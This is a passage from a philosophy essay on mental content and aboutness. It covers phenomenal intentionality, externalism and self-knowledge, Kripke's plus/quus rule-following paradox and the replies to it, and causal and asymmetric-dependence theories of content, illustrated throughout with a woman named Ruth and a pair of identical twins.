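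Mendelovici thinks that thoughts have too little feel to supply all the content people normally credit them with. She holds that all genuine aboutness is phenomenal, and treats the rest of a thought's supposed content as representation in a derived sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Bourget, in work as recent as 2025, among those who also think the feel of thought is thin. David Pitt, author of *The Quality of Thought* (2024), thinks that feel is rich enough to determine what we think.

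People might also have such experiences without being aware of them. Sam Coleman holds in "The Quality of Unconscious Thought" (2025) that this may be true of some unconscious states. If so, Wilson may have missed the feel of his second thought. But that would also weaken the case for such feels, which relies heavily on what people notice when they attend to their own minds.

Pitt's argument starts from how people know their own thoughts, and it doesn't depend on noticing a feel in each example. People can tell their conscious thoughts from their other mental states, tell one thought from another, and identify what they are thinking, without working it out from evidence. Pitt argues that they could do this only if each thought had its own feel and that feel constituted its content.

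Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, tests this by imagining people who behave exactly as we do and have all our sensations, images and inner speech, but whose thoughts have no feel beyond these. One of them sees a tomato, silently says "that's a round tomato", and reports without inference that he believes it is one. Pautz sees no good reason to deny that the man knows what he believes. Pitt would answer that the man lacks the direct knowledge that we have. That may be right, but Pitt then has to show that we have such knowledge, and the ease with which people report their thoughts isn't enough to show it.

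### Rabbits and rabbit parts

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson also use the feel of thought to answer a puzzle from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of rabbit parts still joined together. Quine argued that nothing in what people say or do determines which of the two they are talking about. Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept that no physical facts could settle this. But they think it obvious that people have thoughts about rabbits and not about collections of joined parts, and they explain this by saying that the two thoughts feel different.

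Pautz replies that they don't show that every physical explanation fails. They also neglect the possibility that ordinary sensory experience, together with how people reason and behave, is enough to settle what someone means. Pautz himself favours a view of this kind. Someone who takes aboutness as basic, much as Searle does, can also say that people have determinate thoughts without saying that thoughts have a special feel.

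Pautz's imagined people also raise a difficulty for the claim that determinate content is obvious. Since they talk exactly as we do, their philosophers also insist that they obviously think about rabbits and not rabbit parts. If determinate content requires the extra feel, those philosophers are wrong, although they are just as confident as Horgan and Graham. This suggests that our confidence is poor evidence that the feel makes our thoughts determinate, though it doesn't prove that our thoughts are indeterminate.

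Even if the two thoughts do feel different, that alone doesn't explain why one of the feelings is about rabbits. Galen Strawson answers, in a 2010 passage that Pautz quotes, that experience "just can" make content determinate. Horgan and Graham said in 2010 that the details of their account still had to be worked out. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality but calls such claims "largely programmatic" so far. White tries to do better by examining how attention and the grouping of separate shapes help determine what people perceive. This approach is more promising, but it concerns perception and would need much more work to explain the difference between two thoughts about rabbits.

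### What God would see in Ruth's experience

Even if the defenders of phenomenal intentionality are right about all of this, Ruth's double, who travelled with Simon, may still have exactly the same experience as Ruth. Horgan and Tienson discuss a similar case, in which the reader thinks of Bill Clinton and a double on Twin Earth has a thought that feels the same. They say that the double is thinking of a different man, because whom a thought refers to also depends on how the thinker is related to that person. A duplicate who had never been in contact with anyone would seem to himself to be thinking of a man called Bill Clinton, but his thought would refer to nobody.

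Galen Strawson makes the same concession. He says that if God could look into his mind and grasp the experience of his thinking, God would certainly know what he was thinking about, *given* that God also knew his causal circumstances. Strawson exempts thoughts about things such as the number 2, which he says require no causal circumstances. But Ruth is thinking of a man, so on Strawson's view too God would have to know about the train.

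This concession is therefore fully compatible with Wittgenstein's claim that God could not have seen there *whom* we were speaking of. It contradicts a broader claim that the argument about images and inner words may seem to support, namely that nothing in the mind is about anything without a language and a setting. If phenomenal intentionality exists, God could see that Ruth was thinking of a man with a beard and a cough whom she took to be real, but not which man he was.

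Horgan and Tienson nevertheless regard narrow content as more fundamental than reference, because they think it determines what someone would have to be like for Ruth to be thinking of him. On their view, her experience comes with presuppositions, such as that there was a coughing man in her compartment, and her thought refers to whoever satisfies them, or comes near enough. This makes their view vulnerable to Kripke's objection to the description theory. If Ruth eventually remembered only that the man had swum the Channel, Simon would satisfy her presupposition, but she would still be thinking of Daniel. They can reply that her relation to Daniel also matters, but then her presuppositions alone don't determine what someone must be like for her to be thinking of him.

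Some defenders concede nothing about content. Katalin Farkas, in "Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise" (2008), and Pitt, in his 2024 book, hold that thinkers with the same experience think the same thing. On Farkas's view, Ruth and her double have the same thought, and the setting determines only which brother makes it true. This may be a good way to use the word "content", but God would still have to look at the setting to find out which brother's health mattered to the thought's truth.

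### Saying whom one meant

If Ruth says that she is worried about the man from the train, her sister will normally take her word for it and won't ask how she knows. Philosophers call the special standing of a person's sincere statements about what she is thinking *first-person authority*. This authority is puzzling if whom Ruth means depends on facts outside her. She then seems unable to tell whom her thought is about by examining it, just as an expert can't tell a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery by examining the note.

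Wittgenstein would say that a thinker doesn't examine her experience to find out whom she means. In the *Investigations* (§§680–681) he considers a man who says that he cursed and that he meant N when he did so. Wittgenstein doesn't care whether the man was looking at a picture of N, imagining him or saying his name. Nobody asks the man whether he is sure that his curse was connected with N, as if he might have meant to curse N and cursed somebody else instead. A picture may well come to mind when someone says "I meant him", but Wittgenstein compares it (§663) to an illustration in a story, which usually means little to a person who doesn't know the story.

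On this account, a speaker who says "I meant him" is explaining her earlier words and telling other people how to take them, as in the reply about the pain and the piano. She isn't reporting something she has observed in her mind. If a woman asks a removal man to take "the table" and he asks which one, she says "the one by the window" without first searching her memory for an act of meaning. Her answer normally settles which table he should take.

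This explains well why people don't ask for evidence, but it doesn't fully explain why they are right to trust the answer. The woman may have changed her mind and said that she had meant that table all along, or she may honestly misremember. Wittgenstein's account also fits awkwardly with the fact that most people would say they know whom they meant. He holds (§679) that although I can't doubt that I meant this, I can't be certain of it or know it either, presumably because he thinks that talk of knowledge makes sense only where doubt does.

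Ruth's authority also doesn't cover which twin she means, since the best answer she can give is "the man from the train." If her sister wants to know which twin that was, she should find out who was in the compartment.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

In "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), Burge defends externalism while maintaining that people know their own thoughts. Suppose Ruth thinks, "I am now thinking that he is ill." She can't think this without also thinking that he is ill, so her thought about what she is thinking makes itself true. Burge calls such thoughts *self-verifying*.

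When Ruth describes her thought "he is ill" to herself, her surroundings can't cause a mismatch between the thought and the description, because whatever makes the thought about Daniel also makes the description about him. If Simon had been on the train, she would have been thinking that Simon was ill, and her description would have been about Simon too. So she can describe her thought correctly without first finding out who was on the train. Burge compares this with perception. Someone can know by looking that there is a cup on the table without first checking that the light is normal and her eyes work.

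This is a good reply to the objection that an externalist would have to investigate her surroundings before she could know what she was thinking, but it covers only a few cases. The American philosopher Paul Boghossian pointed out that it doesn't cover a thought that has just passed, because Ruth can be wrong when she says that she was thinking of him a minute ago. It doesn't cover most hopes and fears either, because she can judge that she hopes he has seen a doctor when she no longer cares.

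The knowledge that Burge secures is also rather thin. A walker lost in fog can't be wrong when she says "I am here", but that won't help her find herself on a map. Similarly, Ruth can know that she is thinking of *him* while being unable to tell him from his brother. Burge would accept this, since he denies that a person must be able to rule out every thought she might have had in other surroundings to know the thought she has.

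### Moved without noticing

Boghossian developed a harder case in "Content and Self-Knowledge" (1989). Suppose someone moves a sleeping man from Earth to Twin Earth. On the first morning his word "water" presumably still refers to water, because he learned it on Earth. But after he has spent years talking with the inhabitants and drinking from their taps, his thoughts will be about the local liquid, and he won't have noticed the change. Horgan and Tienson set such cases aside in a note. They say that a change in content brings a change in feel only where the thinker can notice the change, so he can't tell from the feel of his thoughts what has happened.

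Suppose that the man goes back and forth several times, and that someone eventually tells him about the moves without giving any dates. If he is then asked whether he was thinking of water or of the other liquid on a certain day last spring, he can't say. Boghossian argues:

1. If the man has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew last spring.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know now which liquid he was thinking of last spring.
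4. So he didn't know last spring either.

Something like this could happen to Ruth without space travel. Suppose she gets to know Daniel, who works in the ticket office at her station. He then emigrates, and Simon takes over his job and name. At first, when she thinks "Daniel looks tired", she has mistaken Simon for his brother. But after ten years almost everything she believes about the man in the ticket office comes from Simon, and it becomes natural to say that she is thinking of Simon, though she couldn't say when this changed.

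The most direct reply is to reject Boghossian's first premise. People can lose knowledge without forgetting anything if they learn something that gives them a reason to doubt it. A woman may know that the painting in her hall is an original, then cease to know it when she hears that burglars have been replacing paintings with copies. Burge gave a different reply in "Memory and Self-Knowledge" (1998), arguing that memory can preserve an earlier thought along with its content, so the man can still recall what he was thinking last spring. But he can't tell whether that thought was about the liquid he now calls "water".

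The drawback of both replies is that they allow that a person may be unable to tell by reflection whether two of her own thoughts are about the same thing. She may then reason badly without making any mistake she could detect. Suppose Ruth remembers that Daniel taught her son chess before he emigrated. She thinks the man in the ticket office is Daniel, and concludes that this man taught her son chess. Her argument looks valid to her, but "Daniel" may refer to one brother when she remembers the lessons and to the other when she thinks of the ticket office. Boghossian used a similar example, about the singer Luciano Pavarotti and his double on Twin Earth, in "Externalism and Inference" (1992). He concluded that externalism conflicts with the idea that people can tell just by thinking whether their reasoning is valid.

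This is a real drawback, but internalists who accept that thoughts refer to people face a similar one. Loar mentions Kripke's example of a person who believes both that Paderewski plays well and that Paderewski doesn't. This makes sense if the person has heard of Paderewski both as a pianist and as a politician, and hasn't realised that they are the same man. He can't discover this by reflection. If people can mistake one man for two without any fault in their reasoning, it isn't so surprising that they can also mistake two men for one.

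### Knowing about the world from an armchair

The American philosopher Michael McKinsey argued in "Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access" (1991) that externalism would give people too much knowledge. In a simplified form, his argument is:

1. Oscar can know just by reflection that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, Oscar can know by philosophical reasoning alone that nobody could think this unless a certain fact about the outside world held, for example that there is water.
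3. So Oscar can know, without leaving his armchair, that there is water.
4. But nobody can know this without some contact with the world.

McKinsey concluded that an externalist can't also hold that people have this special access to their own thoughts. A few externalists keep both views and accept the surprising result. Sarah Sawyer argued in "Privileged Access to the World" (1998) that a person who has the concept of water can learn through this access that there is water. Her position is consistent, but most philosophers find it hard to believe.

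Burge's version of externalism suggests a less drastic answer. He allowed that someone could think about water in a world without any, for instance if other people there had worked out what such a liquid would be like. Oscar can then infer only that either there is water or something else in his surroundings accounts for his concept, which is much less startling than inferring that there is water. But we can then no longer tell by philosophy alone which outside facts a given thought depends on.

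Crispin Wright and the British philosopher Martin Davies answered that an argument can be valid and have true premises but still be useless for learning its conclusion. In Wright's example, someone sees a player put the ball in the net, infers that he has scored a goal, and concludes that a football match is in progress. If she had wondered whether the players were actors making a film, seeing the ball in the net wouldn't have entitled her to call it a goal. Perhaps Oscar similarly can't use his knowledge of his own thought to settle a doubt about whether there is water. His self-knowledge would then be less independent of the world than it seemed, because he would already have to be entitled to assume that there is water, or at least to ignore the doubt, before he could claim to know what he is thinking.

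Ruth's case is simpler, because it is doubtful that she can know by reflection alone that there is someone she is thinking of. If she had dreamed the journey, she would still say that she was thinking of a particular man, but no such man would exist. By reflecting, she can learn that her thought purports to be about someone, which is what Loar said his thoughts about real and hallucinated lemons had in common. She knows that the man exists because she sat opposite him on Tuesday, so she doesn't need to check on Thursday.

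## Whether anything about a person fixes which rule she follows

Ruth hopes that the man on the train has seen a doctor. She learned the word "doctor" from a few examples, but it is true of a great many people, most of whom she will never meet. We would naturally say that the examples taught her a rule, which settles whom the word applies to in new cases. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagined a sceptic who claims that no fact about a person determines which rule she has been following. We could find out whom Ruth was thinking of by looking at the train, but according to the sceptic, there is nowhere we could look to find out what she means by a general word.

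### Plus and quus

Kripke's example comes from arithmetic, where a rule gives a definite answer in every case. Suppose Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. This is unlikely, but everyone has done only a finite number of sums, so for each person some larger number would work. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers "125".

The sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer "5". He suggests that by "+" she has always meant a function called *quus*, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

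- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All of Ruth's earlier sums were like those in the top two rows, so her answers fit both functions. Wittgenstein describes a similar case in §185 of the *Investigations*, in which a pupil has learned to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way.

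The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. He disputes only whether "125" is the right answer given what Ruth meant by "+", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. He grants that her memory is perfect and that she never miscalculates. He asks about the past because he couldn't state his question if he began by doubting what words mean now. But Kripke argues that if nothing made it true that she meant plus last week, nothing makes it true that she means plus today.

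To answer the sceptic, Ruth must cite a fact that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. The fact must also explain why, given what she meant, she *ought* to say "125", not just why she will.

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, points out that the problem applies to all expressions, not just those about numbers. Ruth might use "green" to mean green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards. She might use "Daniel" to mean Daniel until the end of this year and his brother after that. Nothing she has said so far conflicts with either suggestion.

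### Images, instructions and feelings

Ruth may protest that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she can count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic replies that she has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" she has always meant *quount*. In Kripke's definition, quoted in the lecture notes *Skepticism About Meaning 2*, to quount a heap is to count it normally, unless someone made it by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more items. In that case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any words she uses to explain "count" in the same way, just as every new arrow in Wittgenstein's column allowed two readings. A mental picture of two heaps coming together also fits both counting and quounting.

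Perhaps meaning addition by "+" has a special feel. Kripke supposes that a person gets a particular kind of headache whenever she thinks of the "+" sign, and asks how she could work out from the headache whether to say "125" or "5". Defenders of phenomenal intentionality will object that the feel of understanding isn't like a headache. But meaning addition would still have to feel different to Ruth from meaning any function that differs from it only for numbers too long for anyone to think about. It is hard to believe that these would all feel different to her.

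Kripke answers many people's first reaction, that plus is simpler than quus, by arguing that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about. A detective may reasonably prefer the simplest account of who broke the window, but only because somebody broke it, and her preference doesn't make anyone guilty.

### What she would have said

A more promising suggestion is that Ruth meant plus because of her dispositions. Nobody asked her for 68 + 57 last week, but if somebody had, she would have said "125". On this account, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give their quum, which is Kripke's word for the result of quus. This rules out the original quus, since Ruth was never disposed to say "5".

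Kripke's first objection is that Ruth's dispositions, like her past answers, are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore define another function, *skaddition*, which gives the sum of any two numbers small enough for her to have some disposition to add them, and 5 for all other pairs. Every answer she would ever give fits both addition and skaddition.

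She might reply that she would give the right answer if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke says nobody knows what would happen then, since such a brain might drive her mad. She might say instead that she would give the sum if she could carry out her intentions with "+", but then she has assumed that she intends addition, which is what she had to show.

Fodor thought Kripke was asking too much. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), he pointed out that physicists say how a gas would behave if its molecules were perfectly elastic, although nobody knows what else would be true in such a world. This is a fair reply to the demand that we describe Ruth's enlarged brain in detail. But a physicist has a theory that specifies which complications to ignore. We want to ignore Ruth's tiredness and limited memory because they stop her from adding, and the sceptic will ask how we know they stop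 her from adding rather than from following some other rule.

The other main objection concerns mistakes. Suppose that Ruth is disposed to answer "10" to 6 + 5, "11" to 6 + 6 and "12" to 6 + 7. We would say that she means plus and gets these sums wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function and gets them right. A defender can add that she would correct herself if she checked. Kripke thinks that some people would go on making the same mistake, and we can't exclude them by saying that they check badly unless we already know which function they mean. (Appealing to a calculator doesn't help. It also runs out of digits and sometimes breaks, and what counts as a fault depends on what its designers wanted it to do.)

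Kripke believed that almost all objections to explaining meaning by dispositions came down to one point, that Ruth's dispositions are about what she *would* do, whereas what she means determines what she *should* do. By itself, this point is weaker than he supposed. Paul Horwich, a British philosopher, replies that a plain fact can have consequences for what someone ought to do when combined with a general principle, such as that people should believe what is true. If dispositions made it a fact that Ruth means plus, then "68 + 57 = 125" would be true as she uses it, and she ought to accept it. So the serious difficulty is whether dispositions can make it a fact that she means plus.

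### Adding in columns

Jared Warren argues in "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020) that Kripke considers only a crude version of the dispositional account. A person can be unable to answer a question in one step and still be disposed to take each of the steps that lead to the answer. Warren calls a chain of such steps a *composite* disposition.

Adding in columns shows how this works. To add 68 and 57, Ruth starts on the right with 8 + 7, writes 5 and carries 1. Then she adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, and writes 12. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different cases, and Ruth is disposed to deal with all of them. If two numbers each had a trillion digits, she would never finish adding them, but none of the steps would be too hard for her.

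Philosophers who think that the inferences people accept determine what they mean can take the same approach. Anyone who means plus will infer that raising one of two numbers by 1 raises their total by 1. Ruth makes this inference without hesitation. Applied to 56 + 56 = 112, it gives 56 + 57 = 113, but the quum of 56 and 57 is 5, so she can't be following the rule for quus.

The sceptic can still ask why Ruth's disposition shouldn't change after a million columns, since she will be asleep or dead by then and so isn't, in the ordinary sense, disposed to do anything with the next one. Blackburn compares her disposition to the fragility of a glass. The glass could break in any number of places and at any number of times, and its fragility isn't finite just because it can break only once. Nobody describes the glass as fragile on Earth and "quagile" on some planet it will never reach. Similarly,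 it seems reasonable to say that Ruth has one disposition for dealing with a column, wherever the column comes.

Warren's points answer the objection about finite dispositions better than the one about mistakes, because someone who regularly forgets to carry has a faulty step in her chain. Warren also assumes that treating the millionth column in the usual way is doing the *same* thing again, and the sceptic will ask what makes it the same.

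### What an omniscient being would find

Kripke's sceptic lets Ruth cite her behaviour, history and dispositions as well as images and inner words, and says that none of them makes it true that she meant plus. *The meaning paradox* (2020), a handout for a philosophy course, cites a passage in which Kripke says that even God, looking into a person's mind, couldn't determine that she meant addition. Kripke later says the same of her past behaviour and of everything an omniscient God would know.

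This sounds like Wittgenstein's remark but goes much further, because Kripke's sceptic lets God look anywhere, not just into her mind, and still expects him to find nothing that settles which function she means. The argument also has a different form, since it doesn't compare two people as the twin case does. The sceptic claims that no fact determines whether anyone means plus or quus, not that one woman means plus while her exact duplicate means quus.

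Externalists may object that most of Kripke's candidates are facts about a single person. Surroundings can help fix the meaning of a word such as "water", because they include the liquid people learned the word from. They help less with "+", because people don't encounter the addition function as they do water, and every heap of marbles Ruth has counted also fits quus.

### Agreement with other people

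Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person fixes which rule she follows, but he calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". That conclusion also defeats itself, since if it were true, the words that state it would mean nothing. He therefore offers what Kripke calls a *sceptical solution*, in which he grants the sceptic's main point but argues that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed the kind of fact the sceptic demanded.

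According to the sceptical solution, we should ask when people are entitled to say "Ruth means plus" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. A teacher may say it of a pupil who has given the same answers the teacher would give in enough cases, and may take it back if the pupil starts answering "5". The practice is useful because people learn from it whom they can rely on. For example, a customer who asks a grocer for five apples needs to know that the grocer counts the way she does.

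On this account, a person considered on her own can't follow a rule, because nothing separates what is right from what seems right to her. Other people make this distinction possible, since they can tell her that she has made a mistake.

Blackburn objected that a community is no better placed than an individual. Its members are all mortal, so their combined dispositions are finite and fit skaddition as well as addition. They are also fallible. If everyone miscounted the same very long column, they would all be wrong, with no outsiders to correct them. Wright (1984) argued for the same conclusion in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*.

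Kripke partly anticipated this. He claimed only to describe when people are entitled to call an answer right. He denied that the right answer is by definition whatever most people would say, because that would be another attempt to supply the missing fact. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, finds a related distinction in the *Investigations*. A critic there objects that, on Wittgenstein's view, human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. For example, people have to count in much the same way before they can disagree about how many apples there are.

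This reply avoids Blackburn's objection but faces another. According to *Skepticism About Meaning 2*, José Zalabardo argued that if the community's behaviour does select one rule, then it is a fact of the kind the sceptic wanted, and the sceptic can attack it as he attacked the others. If it doesn't select one, people who say that Ruth means plus are still not saying anything true of her that isn't also true of someone who quadds. Wright doubted that the solution was coherent. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means as well as on how things are, so if there are no facts about meaning, there seem to be no facts about which sentences are true, including those in Kripke's book.

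### The rest of §201

Kripke built his interpretation around a paradox in §201 of the *Investigations*. If whatever a person does fits a rule under some interpretation, the rule can't require her to do one thing rather than another. But Wittgenstein then says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He adds, in the remark that Crane borrowed, that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. They show this grasp in practice, when they obey the rule or go against it.

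In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), the philosopher John McDowell argued that Kripke had missed the point of this. The paradox arises only for someone who assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, as in the column of arrows. McDowell's Wittgenstein rejects that assumption, so he faces no paradox and needs no sceptical solution. A walker who turns right at a signpost usually doesn't interpret it. She does what she learned to do when she was trained in the custom of going by signposts.

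Gordon Baker and Hacker also rejected Kripke's reading, but they denied that a custom requires a community. In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), they argued that a custom depends on regular action on many occasions, which a lifelong castaway could achieve alone. They called Kripke's argument "conceptual nihilism" and saw no reason to think that Wittgenstein accepted it.

McDowell and Hacker are very probably right about what Wittgenstein meant, since he says plainly that the paradox is a misunderstanding. It is less clear whether this answers the sceptic. The sceptic can grant that Ruth adds without interpreting anything, and still ask what makes her custom one of adding when the same training and answers would also fit a custom of quadding. McDowell would refuse to describe the custom without mentioning rules, just as Weber refused to describe Jill's painting without mentioning whom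 she meant to paint. He may be right to stop there, but doing so means giving up on saying what following a rule consists in.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Boghossian drew a bolder conclusion in "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989). If Kripke's main arguments succeed, they show that meaning plus doesn't consist in something else, such as having images or dispositions. But the same may be true of many other facts. Perhaps Ruth simply means plus, and this is as basic a fact about her as any.

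Kripke conceded that this might be impossible to refute, but he called it "desperate". He found it mysterious that a state of Ruth's finite mind could cover infinitely many sums, most of which she will never consider, and that she could know about that state directly. Wright replied that ordinary intentions are like this. If a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses, his intention covers countless possible trespassers he has never thought of. Nobody finds this strange, and he doesn't need evidence to know what he intends.

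The example shows that the sceptic is asking about something very familiar, but it doesn't show how the landowner's intention comes to be about trespassers and not *quesspassers*, who are trespassers until the end of the year and invited guests afterwards. Boghossian could say that it just is about trespassers, but he would then have to say how this basic fact relates to the rest of a person. If two women could be alike in every other way while one meant plus and the other meant quus, meaning would seem to have nothing to do with how people live or think. If they couldn't, something about the rest of their lives apparently does determine what they mean, and it is reasonable to ask how.

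### Natural properties

David Lewis, an American philosopher, looked for the answer in the things that words refer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that the members of any set of actual and possible things, however miscellaneous, share a property that nothing else has. All electrons therefore share one such property, and three teapots and the Eiffel Tower share another. Lewis called a property *natural* to the extent that the things that have it really resemble one another.

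In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) replies to Putnam's argument that a whole theory can come out true under countless rearrangements of what its words refer to. Lewis agrees that nothing we say or think could exclude all the perverse interpretations, but he argues that reference also depends on how *eligible* the candidates are, and that more natural things and properties are more eligible. In one of his examples, a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter is always a few steps behind a cat called Bruce. The chunk's edges, unlike Bruce's, don't coincide with any change in density or chemical make-up, so a name that might otherwise fit either one refers to the cat.

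Lewis weighed eligibility against how well an interpretation fits what people say and do, so philosophers can talk about quus when they take the trouble to define it. But nothing Ruth says or does favours quus, and addition is the more natural function. Lewis therefore thought the beginner was right to answer Kripke that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding means doing something different. By the same reasoning, Ruth's slips count as mistakes in adding, because addition is also more natural than a function that matches them all.

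Lewis holds that naturalness helps to make it a fact that she means plus, whereas in the appeal Kripke rejected, simplicity was only evidence about a fact that something else had settled. Naturalness also gives us a reason, which Warren's account lacked, to say that dealing with the millionth column is doing the same thing again.

This view requires believing that some resemblances are real whatever anyone thinks of them. That is plausible for electrons and cats, but less obviously so for functions on numbers. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) explores versions of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, that do without perfectly natural properties. Such a version still needs a way to rank addition above quus that doesn't just reflect our habits, because the sceptic would ask which habits those are.

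If Lewis's answer is right and naturalness is the same everywhere, God would not have to look at Ruth's surroundings to find out that she means plus. He could work it out from her dispositions and his general knowledge of which functions are natural.

### Whether determinate thought could be physical

The American philosopher James Ross used Kripke's puzzle for a different purpose. In "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992), he argued:

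1. Some thinking is determinate. When Ruth adds, she really is adding, and not doing something that has merely given the same results so far.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because whatever it does fits many incompatible functions.
3. So some thinking is not a physical process.

Ross defended the first step by arguing that no one can consistently deny it. Anyone who argues that we never really add or reason validly relies on valid reasoning to make the case, and has to understand addition to explain how it differs from quus.

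This is a good reason to reject the sceptic's conclusion, but it leaves the second step in doubt. Lewis and Warren both claim to show how a physical creature could mean plus. Boghossian's view suggests instead that a physical creature might have a basic property of meaning plus that we can't explain in physical terms.

It is also unclear whether being immaterial would help. Kripke's sceptic never assumed that the mind was physical, and he raised the same difficulty for images, feelings and special mental states. An immaterial thought that occurs at a particular time would still have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums that nobody has considered. If Ross replies that such a thought is determinate by nature, he gives the answer Kripke called desperate, and a physicalist could give the same answer about a brain state.

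## Whether causes, functions or structure can give a state its content

Unlike Searle, most philosophers who think the mind is physical want to explain aboutness in terms of things that are not themselves about anything, rather than treat it as basic. Philosophers call this *naturalising* content. Such an explanation can't rely on what a thinker intends, what her teachers meant or what her neighbours' words refer to, because all of these are already about something.

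The case of the twins suggests that something must be added to Ruth's inner state to make it about Daniel. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the similar example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph is apparently of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it, not because it looks more like her. The American philosopher Dennis Stampe revived causal theories in 1977, and his successors have spent much of their effort trying to say what counts as the right part.

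### A cow on a dark night

The simplest causal theory is that a brain state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that Ruth's brain enters state H when she sees a horse, and that H is her thought of a horse. One dark night she passes a field, sees a cow and thinks, "There's a horse." She is mistaken, but the theory implies that she is right. Because cows on dark nights also cause H, H would represent anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, and the animal in the field is one of those.

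Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, since a disjunction is an "either … or" statement. Many causes of H don't involve a mistake. If a friend asks Ruth what kind of animal Lady Godiva rode, the question puts her brain into state H, but H doesn't represent questions. When Ruth sees a horse in daylight, light reflected from the horse forms an image on her retina. A causal theorist has to explain why H represents the horse and not the image, which is known as the *distality problem*.

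One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. Fodor objected that H might then represent a *horse in good light*, since a horse in good light causes H in those conditions. He also saw no reason why H should represent the same thing at night as it does by day.

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, started from information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that one event *indicates* another if, given the first event and certain background conditions, the probability of the second is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a ringing doorbell, which indicates a visitor if only visitors ever ring the doorbells in the neighbourhood. It would no longer do so if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them.

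Because an event can't indicate something that isn't the case, Dretske needed another way to allow for mistakes. He suggested that a brain state acquires its content while a person is learning. Adults correct Ruth as a child until only horses put her into state H. From then on H represents horses, and she is mistaken if anything else puts her into H. Fodor replied that a cow passing on a dark night just before the lessons ended would also have caused H. So we could equally say that Ruth had learned to use H for horses and for cows on dark nights. The natural answer, that her teachers meant her to learn about horses, relies on the content of their thoughts.

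### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the fact that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows on dark nights cause H only because Ruth takes them for horses, so if horses didn't cause H, cows wouldn't either. The reverse isn't true. Ruth could learn to recognise cows in the dark, and horses would still cause H. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, H represents horses if:

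1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, it does so only because horses do, and horses would still cause H if it didn't.
3. This dependence holds at the time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

Fodor used "law" to mean a generalisation that holds other things being equal, like those of geology. He included the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but the dog's saliva doesn't represent food.

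Some causes of H don't seem to depend on horses. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a surgeon could presumably produce such a state with a well-placed electrode, whatever else causes it.

Putnam raised a different difficulty in the lecture *A Theory of Reference*. Soldiers cause people to use the word "soldier", but so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor's theory requires that real soldiers would still cause uses of the word if pretenders didn't. Putnam thought that as long as "soldier" means soldier, pretenders will cause people to use it. If they didn't, it would probably be because the word meant something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause people to use it either. Fodor could imagine a world where everyone always sees through pretenders, but Putnam considered that world too different from ours to be relevant.

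The theory also does badly with things that people can't tell apart. People once couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, and called both "jade". At that time, neither could have stopped causing the thought of jade unless the other had stopped too, so the dependence ran both ways. Similarly, any change in Ruth that stopped her responding to Daniel's face would stop her responding to his brother Simon's. Fodor designed his theory mainly for general concepts such as *horse*, so this doesn't refute it, but the theory doesn't help us determine which man she is thinking of.

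Fodor's theory may also be circular. Many things could produce a given pattern of brain activity, and it would be odd if cows could produce H only because horses can. The obvious explanation is that H already means *horse* and Ruth mistakes cows for horses. But that explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. Fodor can answer that the dependence only has to exist, whatever the reason for it. This keeps his theory consistent but leaves unexplained how a brain state comes to be about horses.

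Combining causal theories doesn't seem to help either. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solve both.

### What the frog sees

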